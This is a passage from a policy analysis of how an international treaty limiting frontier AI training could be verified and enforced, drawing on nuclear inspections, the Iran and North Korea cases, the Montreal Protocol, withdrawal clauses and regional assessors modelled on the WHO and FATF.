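All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They think a thorough search of ownership records might still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A tenth of those could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 23 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which a large warship's nuclear reactor could supply, so a state might not have to draw the power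 from its public grid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds that underwater data centres would be hard to find by satellite, and that developers could spread training over many small sites.

Satellites will also become less useful as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart put the growth in computing per watt at a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued for five years, a 10 MW site could do about ten times as much computing as today while looking much the same from space.

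The 10 MW limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. A state with a secret site would also have to keep its suppliers, builders and staff quiet. Finding such sites should get easier once a registry covers every new chip, because they would have to rely on ageing hardware. Governments could therefore gain a lot by starting the registry early, even before they agree on what to prohibit.

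### Three inspections or seven

Nuclear negotiators also had to decide how much doubt they could tolerate. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the Americans asked for seven.

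Daley argues that neither number came from science alone. Each also reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. If one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year were a secret test, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, and both countries continued them for decades.

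Opponents of a complete ban could also point out that a state could cheat by setting off an explosion in a large enough underground cavity, which would weaken the tremor. Digging the cavity in secret would have been difficult, but opponents could assume the conditions most favourable to cheating and call any remaining risk unacceptable. Daley expects similar arguments over AI compute thresholds, where hidden clusters and scattered training runs are possible but of uncertain importance.

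He describes a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the other country then demand stronger proof, which requires more intrusive inspections and increases the fear of spying. Better AI tools could make this worse, because they help inspectors infer secrets as well as breaches.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by Panda and James McKeon, reaches similar conclusions from experience with nuclear weapons policy. It argues that politics has been a greater obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and warns against planning around the worst case. It calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". An AI treaty would have to settle many of these, such as whether a model that a developer trains in three stages at three companies counts as one training run or three.

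They also urge experts to start the technical work before a political opening appears. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later the two countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests. Daley notes that the scientists who developed methods for verifying a complete ban took two decades, which is far too slow for AI. Some joint work on AI has begun: *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), which has American and Chinese co-authors, sets out possible methods and calls for further research and testing.

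A workable standard would specify what inspectors must detect, how reliably and how soon. For instance, the parties could require a 90% chance of detecting any undeclared training run above 10²⁶ FLOP before it finished. IAEA safeguards already pair an amount of nuclear material with a deadline for detection. With such a standard, negotiators could judge whether a possible loophole mattered. Without one, opponents of the treaty could always point to another way to cheat that inspectors had not ruled out.

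### Protecting secrets during inspections

A thorough inspection could reveal trade secrets, as well as which data centres do military work, how quickly a country could mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. Even routine records could become useful to an opponent that kept them and analysed them later with better AI.

Inspectors can reduce this risk by collecting less information. They could measure a locked room's power use from outside instead of reading the files inside. If they needed to rerun a computing job, they could use a sealed machine that the host destroyed afterwards. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on the inspectors' promises.

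Cryptography may help too. Lawfare describes methods that would let a developer run an agreed program on its private data and reveal only the result, along with proof that the program ran correctly. The program might add up the compute used in a training run without exposing the code. But the proof cannot show that the developer supplied all its data, so inspectors would need separate evidence of that.

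One possible source of that evidence is the cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of the traffic there, which would make it harder for the operator to alter its records later. The method does not require a processor that both sides trust, which is useful for the United States and China because each would suspect the other's hardware. It would still need long trials before either government relied on it.

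### Who would inspect?

Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements operate without any oversight, and described this as a political choice. Most proposals for AI call for a new international agency, a network of national institutes, or mutual inspections by the United States and China.

An IAEA for AI could apply the same rules in every member state and keep the chip registry in one place. Smaller countries would probably trust its findings more than those of American or Chinese officials. Belfield proposes building it gradually from the existing network of AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test models together and agree on safeguards, and only later monitor compliance and try out data-centre inspections. Access to advanced chips would be the main reward for joining. But the agency would face the same funding and enforcement problems as the IAEA.

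Panda and McKeon also point out that writers on AI often do not distinguish IAEA safeguards from arms control inspections between rivals. An agency modelled on the IAEA might work well in countries that only buy advanced chips, but policing the strategic programmes of the two leading powers would be a different job.

National institutes already exist and know how to test models, but they have much less experience of searching buildings or tracing equipment. As with testing, each would mainly check companies in its own country, and Scher concedes that other governments would find these checks hard to verify. If China said it had made its citizens and companies declare their chips, American officials would have no easy way to check, and Chinese officials would have the same problem if the United States said so.

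Direct inspections between rivals have the strongest precedent. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Each side relied on its own inspectors, and if they were blocked, it could restrict the other side's access. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that governments can rebuild the old treaty system now that there are three leading nuclear powers. An AI deal between two countries would also leave out Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are essential to the chip supply, and every other state that hosts large data centres.

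Combining bilateral and international inspection looks most promising. The United States and China could inspect each other through a jointly governed technical secretariat, as in the arrangement Daley describes. A wider international agency could track chips from the factories and inspect other countries, perhaps with help from regional inspectors. Unlike the NPT, this system would put the two leading powers under inspection too. They would probably accept it only if their own nationals took part in the visits and strict rules protected secrets.

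Any of these bodies would depend on competent national authorities, because companies would send their logs and chip declarations to those authorities first. A government that does not know where its companies' chips are would have little to show inspectors. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task.

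## What happens when a state breaks the treaty, leaves it or never joins?

Inspectors can report a breach, but other governments have to decide how to respond. They usually begin by asking questions and requesting a correction. If that fails, they can withdraw the benefits of membership, suspend parts of the treaty, restrict trade, refer the case to the UN Security Council or take countermeasures of their own. Governments tried most of these steps against North Korea and Iran, and neither country complies with nuclear safeguards today.

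### What the law allows

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how states can respond to a "material breach", which means repudiating a treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A late report on chip stocks would probably not qualify, but a secret training run far above an agreed limit would. If a treaty has only two parties, the injured party may end or suspend it. When there are more, the other parties can end or suspend the treaty by unanimous agreement, either towards the offender alone or for everyone. A state especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

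Arms control treaties raise a harder problem because one party's breach can radically change the position of all the others, and Article 60 then allows any of them to suspend its own obligations. If one leading power secretly trained a prohibited model, its rival and every other party could lawfully resume training. This is fair to the injured states, but it would destroy the limit the treaty was meant to protect. The parties can override Article 60 by writing their own consequences for a breach into the treaty, so negotiators should agree on penalties that fall on the offender and leave the limit in place.

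States can also respond outside the treaty with countermeasures. These are normally illegal acts, such as breaking a trade agreement, that an injured state takes to make the offender stop and repair the harm. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Its commentary, *Countermeasures*, calls them "a feature of a decentralized system". They must be proportionate and cannot involve force. The articles leave open how far states may go if the breach did not injure them directly. This gap matters for AI because a prohibited training run could endanger everyone before it causes any harm.

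The table shows how the steps work in the nuclear regime and what they might look like in an AI treaty.

| Step | Nuclear regime | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and correction | IAEA asks for explanations and access; its board can demand a remedy | Written explanation within days, then an inspection |
| Loss of benefits | Board can cut technical aid and ask for equipment back | No subsidised computing or early access to models |
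| Suspension | IAEA can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights | No vote or council seat, but all duties continue |
| Trade measures | Suppliers stop nuclear exports | Suppliers stop selling chips and cloud services |
| Security Council | Board reports the state; the Council can order sanctions | The same, subject to the same vetoes |
| Countermeasures | Governments act on their own | Governments agree on a response in advance |

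Under the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty, a state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The treaty's council could then order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992, years after the deadline. It told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors analysed swabs and waste samples and found signs that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed two places where it seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both places. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it was leaving the treaty.

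The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions because China opposed them. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but American commanders expected a war with enormous casualties. The United States instead negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

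The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the deal collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it withdrew again, claiming that it needed only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. The Security Council took no action then, and imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea has tested five more bombs since then and now has dozens of warheads.

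Detection worked well for plutonium, but the agency could not make North Korea open the two suspected sites. Referral to the UN Security Council then failed because China did not want to destabilise its neighbour. The withdrawal clause made matters worse by letting North Korea claim that its obligations had ended, even though it had built up its nuclear programme while still a party to the treaty.

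### Iran

The Security Council responded far more strongly to Iran. After the IAEA's board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities, then passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran kept adding centrifuges and had installed about 19,000 by 2013. But sanctions, particularly American and European ones on oil and banking, probably helped persuade it to negotiate.

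In the resulting 2015 deal, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and closer inspections, and other governments lifted sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018. Iran kept to its commitments at first but eventually resumed prohibited activities, as Davenport (2025) recounts in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The deal had a strong penalty for an Iranian breach but none for an American exit, so Iran lost much of its reward while still obeying the rules.

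Iran's penalty was the return of United Nations sanctions through a procedure called snapback. A permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto new sanctions. Under snapback, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay but won only four of the fifteen votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 28 September and included an arms embargo, a ban on enrichment, asset freezes and trade restrictions (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*).

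Russia refused to accept the result, telling the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran argued that the three European countries had effectively left the deal themselves and lost the right to complain, according to IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reported that a year later China and Russia were still blocking the committee that oversees the sanctions. Snapback got around the veto but could not make governments enforce the sanctions.

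The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States then struck Iran too, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. A second war began in February 2026 and ended with a preliminary deal in June. Iran pledged not to build a nuclear weapon, a promise that the IAEA's chief said would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026)).

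On 9 September 2026, with inspectors still shut out of the bombed sites, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act. Iran says it will accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Its ambassador to the agency called safe access to the sites "materially impossible", while the United States and three European governments said no technical obstacle remained, as Murphy reported.

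Talks have stalled too. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that on 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. The next day the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran is thought to keep its enriched uranium. In September 2025 Iran's president had promised to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, now reports growing calls to reconsider membership, including from the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader.

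Iran's case suggests that sanctions can bring a state to negotiate, but that a settlement lasts only while both sides honour it. It also suggests that the Security Council would be a poor final authority for an AI treaty, because the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. Trade measures and the loss of benefits could instead take effect automatically, unless a large majority of the parties voted to stop them.

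### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used trade restrictions to influence countries that had not joined. From 1990 its parties banned imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-parties. From 1993 they also banned exports of the chemicals to non-parties and imports from them of products, such as refrigerators, that contained the chemicals. Non-parties that could show they were meeting the limits were exempt, which made the rules easier to defend as environmental protection.

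A country outside the protocol therefore risked losing both its supplies and its customers, and this threat grew as more countries joined. Suppose a country would gain $2 billion a year by staying out of a treaty, but would lose $3 billion a year if it lost all its trade in the restricted goods. If the treaty's members account for a fifth of that trade, exclusion costs the country about $600 million, so it stays out. Once their share reaches four-fifths, exclusion costs $2.4 billion and the country does better by joining.

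Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, partly because of its trade limits. Industry was also developing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Money helped with breaches too. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline for phasing out the chemicals, the parties restricted its exports and foreign donors paid to close the factories that made them. Production stopped about five years later. Mild pressure worked because Russia was short of money and was not determined to keep making the chemicals.

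Advanced chips look like the best equivalent for AI, because so few companies can make them. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, chip sales between parties would be approved by default and sales to anyone else would be refused by default. But chips that a country already owns would keep working for years, so a ban would slow the growth of its computing power more than its current projects. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so access to chips would be a reward to China for joining.

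Suppliers could cut off cloud access within hours and restore it just as quickly, which suits a graduated response. A cut-off would also disrupt hospitals and businesses that had nothing to do with the breach. Governments that feared one might build their own systems or rely on open-weight models, unless the treaty included the supply guarantee discussed earlier.

Parties could also refuse to buy AI services from developers in non-party states. Those developers would lose customers, much as refrigerator makers outside the Montreal Protocol did. Such a ban would do little about open-weight models.

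These measures would probably persuade most countries that buy their AI technology from abroad to join. They would be much weaker if the United States or China stayed out, because either could supply other countries outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol had the support of the United States, the largest producer of ozone-destroying chemicals, from the start.

### When should an agreement end?

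Some states will limit their AI development only if they know how the limits could end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper for a July workshop in Seoul, examines this question for a cap on training compute agreed by NATO's members and China. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, none of which specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty should end. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before then.

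A compute cap needs better end conditions because it is only a rough measure of danger. Developers may learn to train large models safely, and the cap would then block useful work needlessly. A ban on a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to copy itself without human help, might need no end condition because it targets the danger directly. This suggests that a treaty's red lines and reporting duties could be permanent while its compute cap came up for review.

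Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap mainly by how accurately they track the risk, then by how much freedom they leave states, how easily states can verify them, and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A period without AI incidents is weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety research would track the risk best, but experts do not yet agree on how much progress would be enough.

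The paper therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions. If the parties could not accept its proposals within the five years, they could agree to extend the cap for two years or let the agreement end. Any party could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

Five years would give researchers time to learn what a safe model requires. But if extending the cap needs everyone's agreement, any state that wants to resume training can end it by refusing. Under a rule modelled on snapback, the cap could continue unless a large majority voted to lift it, although some states would hesitate to join for fear of never getting out.

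### What three months' notice would mean

Under the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause if the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also be grounds for leaving. Finke thinks such a change might occur if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. A clear exit clause would at least settle how much notice a departing state must give the others.

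The Non-Proliferation Treaty's three-month notice period for withdrawal would be very short for AI. A state that gave notice would remain bound for those 90 days, but it could use them to collect data, write code and connect its chips. With 100,000 H100s, it could then complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days. Other governments would therefore have 113 days between the notice and the finished model. By comparison, North Korea's first nuclear test came three years and nine months after its final withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

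Better methods would shorten the time further. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, it will fall by about 36% in three months, and the final run would take about 15 days instead of 23. Many parliaments could not pass a sanctions law in the 105 days this would leave, so the response would have to be ready in advance. On the day of the notice, suppliers could stop delivering chips and inspectors could begin counting the ones already there.

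The If Anyone Builds It draft would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving and, during that year, to send its large chip clusters abroad or destroy them under supervision. This would deal with the main danger, but a government that believed its vital interests were at stake would be unlikely to give up its chips before leaving.

Finke chose four months for the opposite reason. If a non-party suddenly started to catch up, members would need to leave in time to stay ahead, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Without such a rival, Finke would have no withdrawal clause. A long notice period and an emergency review might satisfy both concerns. If a non-party was catching up, the review could let members raise the cap for everyone within weeks, and none would have to leave.

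A state that left the treaty would still be responsible for its earlier breaches. The treaty could also require it to return chips it had received as a benefit of membership.

### Protective Actions

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would begin enforcement with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt work on superintelligence. Under the "Protective Actions" article of the If Anyone Builds It draft, such means could include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and using military force to destroy AI hardware.

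Under that article, a party could act against any state, including one that had left the treaty or never joined, if there was credible evidence that the state was building, or was about to build, superintelligence in violation of the treaty's rules. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort except in an emergency. The attacking state would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and targets, and stop once the threat was over. It could not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other parties would promise not to treat the attack as a provocation, and the treaty's council would review it afterwards.

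The trigger is broad because the draft assumes that any unauthorised development above its training limits aims at superintelligence. An unauthorised training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would count. A single government could decide that the evidence was good enough to attack, and the council would judge whether it was right only afterwards.

Enforcement of this kind could start the war it was meant to prevent. A country that had not joined would not have promised to treat the attack as harmless, and might retaliate. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and most governments would not regard a training run as one. A leader could also use weak evidence as an excuse to attack a rival.

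The draft acknowledges that Protective Actions are harmful and "escalatory", so it would require sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first if time allowed. It argues that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so doing nothing could be worse than a limited strike. Scher and colleagues add that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

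This answer is reasonable if the danger is as great as they believe and governments can recognise it in time. But force might not work. The attacks on Iran destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, but inspectors lost track of its uranium. The threat of force would also be least credible against China and the United States, which have both nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI. A government deciding whether to bomb an American or Chinese data centre would have to weigh an uncertain AI disaster against a much more predictable nuclear one.

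Scher and colleagues note that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would give sanctions and negotiation time to work, making force less necessary. Their proposal instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing models, and they accept that a violator could then move much faster.

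## How could regional bodies count in procurement and finance?

Governments that would never use force or risk a trade war over a data centre still choose whose AI they pay for. Public buyers spend roughly an eighth of national income in rich countries, and development banks finance many of the large computer systems in poorer ones. A treaty could use this spending to support its rules by recognising regional bodies as competent assessors, meaning that the treaty's members, public buyers or lenders agree to accept their assessments. If a recognised regional body found that a model complied with the treaty, ministries across the region could buy the model without repeating the tests, and a lender could accept the finding as proof that a borrower had met a loan condition.

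Most governments will never have the staff to test a frontier model. A trial of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen takes biologists, hundreds of volunteers and a copy of the model without its safeguards. A health ministry choosing a chatbot for its clinics has none of these, and it has little bargaining power. Suppose an assessment costs a developer $2 million and a contract with one small country would earn it $500,000. The developer would rather lose the contract. If 20 such countries accept the same assessment, their contracts are worth $10 million in total, and the developer has good reason to cooperate.

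The literature on AI treaties mentions regional bodies in passing, if at all, and no detailed proposal appears to link them to public tenders or development loans. The best evidence on how this could work comes from nuclear inspection, medicines and banking.

### Can a region inspect itself?

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, began inspecting civil nuclear plants in six western European countries around 1960, a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Its inspectors work for the European Commission, not national governments, and they check civil plants in France, which has nuclear weapons, as well as in countries without them. The Commission can also punish companies directly. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for several months after the company mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States.

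During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom's members would in effect be inspecting themselves, and it was most worried about West Germany. The Euratom countries did not want to give up their own system or submit to two sets of inspections. Article III accommodated both sides by letting states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, but the details took years to settle. Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement with the IAEA in 1973, and it took effect in 1977.

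Under this agreement, Euratom inspects and the IAEA checks Euratom's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. The two inspectorates often duplicated each other's work until 1992, when they agreed to share instruments and laboratories and to send one inspector where one was enough. The IAEA still reaches its own conclusion about each country.

Argentina and Brazil both developed uranium enrichment outside international safeguards while under military governments. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants, so they have a reason to look carefully. The IAEA verifies ABACC's findings, much as it does Euratom's.

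Nuclear exporters have given some weight to ABACC's work. Argentina and Brazil have both refused an Additional Protocol, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group wanted to require of anyone buying enrichment or reprocessing technology. In 2011 the group agreed to accept, for the time being, a regional accounting arrangement approved by the IAEA's board instead. This exception suited both countries, but it is weaker than a protocol because ABACC mainly checks declared material, while a protocol also helps inspectors look for undeclared sites.

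An AI treaty could copy this division of labour. The regional body would do most of the checking, and the treaty's secretariat would keep the right to repeat any test. Without that right, other governments would probably make the Soviet objection again.

### Buying medicines on a regulator's word

United Nations agencies buy medicines for many countries whose regulators could not assess every product. The WHO assesses products through its prequalification service, which began with vaccines in 1987 and added medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in 2001. UNICEF buys vaccines from the WHO's list. The Global Fund, which pays for much of the treatment of those three diseases in poor countries, accepts medicines that have passed assessment by either the WHO or a trusted national regulator.

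For years a regulator earned that trust mainly by belonging to an international group that harmonises drug standards. In 2008 the Global Fund published a definition of a "stringent regulatory authority" based on membership of this group. The Asian Development Bank later made this status one of the criteria for money from its $9 billion COVID-19 vaccine facility, according to Devex's *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits*. But governments wanted good regulators outside the group to have a chance to qualify, and asked the WHO for an open process.

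The result is the WHO-listed authority. The draft second edition of the policy, which WHO first published in 2021, sets out how a regulator gains the status:

1. The regulator's government applies. A regional system can apply as a single entity if its members work under a common framework with equivalent requirements.
2. The applicant must reach at least the third of four maturity levels overall, and meet the fourth-level indicators for each function it wants on the list, such as inspecting factories.
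3. Evaluators check how it performs in practice. It may rely on other regulators for some of its work, but it cannot win a listing for a function that it borrows entirely.
4. An advisory committee makes a recommendation, and the WHO publishes the listing with its scope and the evidence behind it.

The WHO first lists a regulator for five years. After renewal, the listing has no end date, but the WHO keeps monitoring the regulator. A worrying event triggers a new evaluation, and the WHO can then remove the regulator and publish its reasons. Buyers decide for themselves how much to use the list.

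WHO (2025) announced that the addition of Australia and Indonesia in December 2025 brought its list to 41 authorities from 39 countries. Thirty of those countries belong to the European medicines network, whose earlier addition was reported in European Pharmaceutical Review's *European authorities recognised for leading medicine regulatory oversight*. Indonesia's was the first stand-alone regulator from a middle-income country on the list, which included no African regulators. The WHO estimated in 2025 that two-thirds of its members' regulators did not have a stable, well-functioning system.

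The African Medicines Agency is meant to help close this gap. African Union states adopted its treaty in 2019, but it began operating only in October 2025 (allAfrica, *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape*, 2026). By late October 2026, 34 of the union's 55 members had ratified the treaty (allAfrica, *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty*, 2026). The agency opened seven expert committees that month, on subjects from clinical trials to factory inspections, but each country still makes its own final decisions.

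Some evidence suggests that pooling this work helps. allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026) cites a review of joint assessments in the East African Community, where the median time fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023. But only ten African regulators have reached the third maturity level, the minimum for a WHO listing. An AI body starting from nothing could easily take as long as the medicines agency did.

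### Grey lists and capital flows

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries created it in 1989 without a treaty. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies extend its reviews to more than 200 countries and territories. Officials from other countries read a state's laws, visit the country, and judge both the laws and their results. A country with poor results usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list".

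A grey-listed country commits to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF and its regional bodies monitor its progress (FATF, 2026). In June, the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam. On 30 October, the FATF removed Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from the list and warned Vietnam about slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026). A separate blacklist covers Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

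Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. The FATF does not ask banks to make extra checks on customers from listed countries, but national regulators encourage firms to include the list in their risk assessments. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas did so in its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026), and the US Treasury's financial crime office gave American banks similar advice, as reported in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A bank that finds the extra work unprofitable may drop its customers in a listed country.

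Gray-listing seems to reduce investment, though estimates vary. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026) found a drop of only 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the time of listing. Part of the gap may be because some investors leave during the review, before the announcement. Verastegui Lira also found that countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks were slow to restore relationships.

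Countries respond to the pressure. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. It is much harder to say whether money laundering fell, since nobody can measure it well.

Critics say the system is hardest on countries with little influence over it. None of the 22 countries on the June list was a full FATF member in its own right, although Turkey and South Africa, both members, have been listed in the past. The United States has never been listed, despite a 2016 review that gave it the lowest grade for knowing who owns its companies. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on its own members, rich countries and large financial centres, and to give the poorest countries more time. An AI version should have such protections from the start,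 because a country may not recover quickly from an unfair listing.

### Conditions on development loans

The World Bank lends mainly to governments, which then run their own tenders under the Bank's procurement rules. Bank staff review many of the larger contracts before the borrower signs them, and the Bank can refuse to pay for a contract that broke the rules. Since 2018 its Environmental and Social Framework has set ten standards on matters such as working conditions, pollution and resettlement, none of which were written with frontier AI in mind.

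Breaking these conditions can have serious consequences. In 2015 the Bank cancelled its funding for a road project in Uganda after residents complained that construction workers had sexually abused girls. This severe penalty also hurt people who needed the road. For AI, refusing to pay for a single contract would usually be fairer than cancelling a whole loan.

Under a 2010 agreement among five large development banks, if one bars a company for more than a year for fraud or corruption, the other four normally bar it too. A company that misled an AI assessor could be barred in the same way, which would cost it far more than losing one tender.

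### What exists for AI in 2026

The closest proposal for AI is Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries. An International AI Organization would judge whether each state has adequate rules and can enforce them. Certified states could refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified states or to sell those states chips. In an optional, stricter version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Enforcement would then continue unless governments agreed to stop it.

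The model comes partly from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and can bar all airlines from a country that does not. Countries that fall short can also get help. After a 2016 audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

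Small states could ask the proposed organisation to monitor AI companies on their behalf, and would then apply any penalties themselves. Governments with leading AI companies would do their own inspections, to prevent secrets from leaking. This makes the proposal easier for them to accept, but a certificate for the United States would depend largely on the work of American officials. Trager and colleagues mention regional standards bodies only as a way for like-minded states to adopt stricter rules.

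In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), scientists repeated the Beijing statement's proposal to tie market access to compliance. They also asked states to work towards recognising one another's safety frameworks, but did not say who should assess whom.

The European Union has the most developed rules. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, an assessment body in another country can certify high-risk AI systems for the EU market if that country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. This arrangement covers products such as biometric systems, but not the dangers of frontier models. To address those dangers, the EU's AI Office can demand information, evaluate models and ask for changes. The office would be the obvious first candidate for recognition.

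Other regions have policies but no comparable assessor. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and 22 members had begun drafting matching national strategies by April 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Arab League has an AI strategy and an ethics charter, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide in 2024. ITU expected ASEAN's planned digital trade agreement to add shared places to test AI and common safeguards for "high-impact" models. These could become the basis of a regional assessor.

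Latin America has no regional AI framework. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues consider binding regional agreements unlikely in the short term (*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research report from Geneva). They expect cooperation to begin with training, incident reporting and a common vocabulary for risks. A Latin American body could start with those tasks and later apply for permission to test models.

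There are also general worldwide arrangements for recognising foreign certificates. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI policies, counts whether a country's accreditation body has joined one of them. Membership suggests that a country can supervise ordinary testing laboratories, but it is weak evidence that anyone there could tell whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability.

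### An illustrative scheme

No organisation has proposed the following scheme, and its numbers are only examples. It applies the WHO's method to AI and adds a right, like the IAEA's, to check a regional body's work.

The treaty's secretariat would recognise a regional body for one or more of three tasks: reviewing national authorities, checking other institutes' test reports, and testing models itself. The body would need secure computers and the legal right to publish findings without its governments' approval, and it could get no more than a fifth of its income from developers. To test models itself, it would also have to pass a blind test by correctly judging at least eight of ten dangerous models and eight of ten harmless ones.

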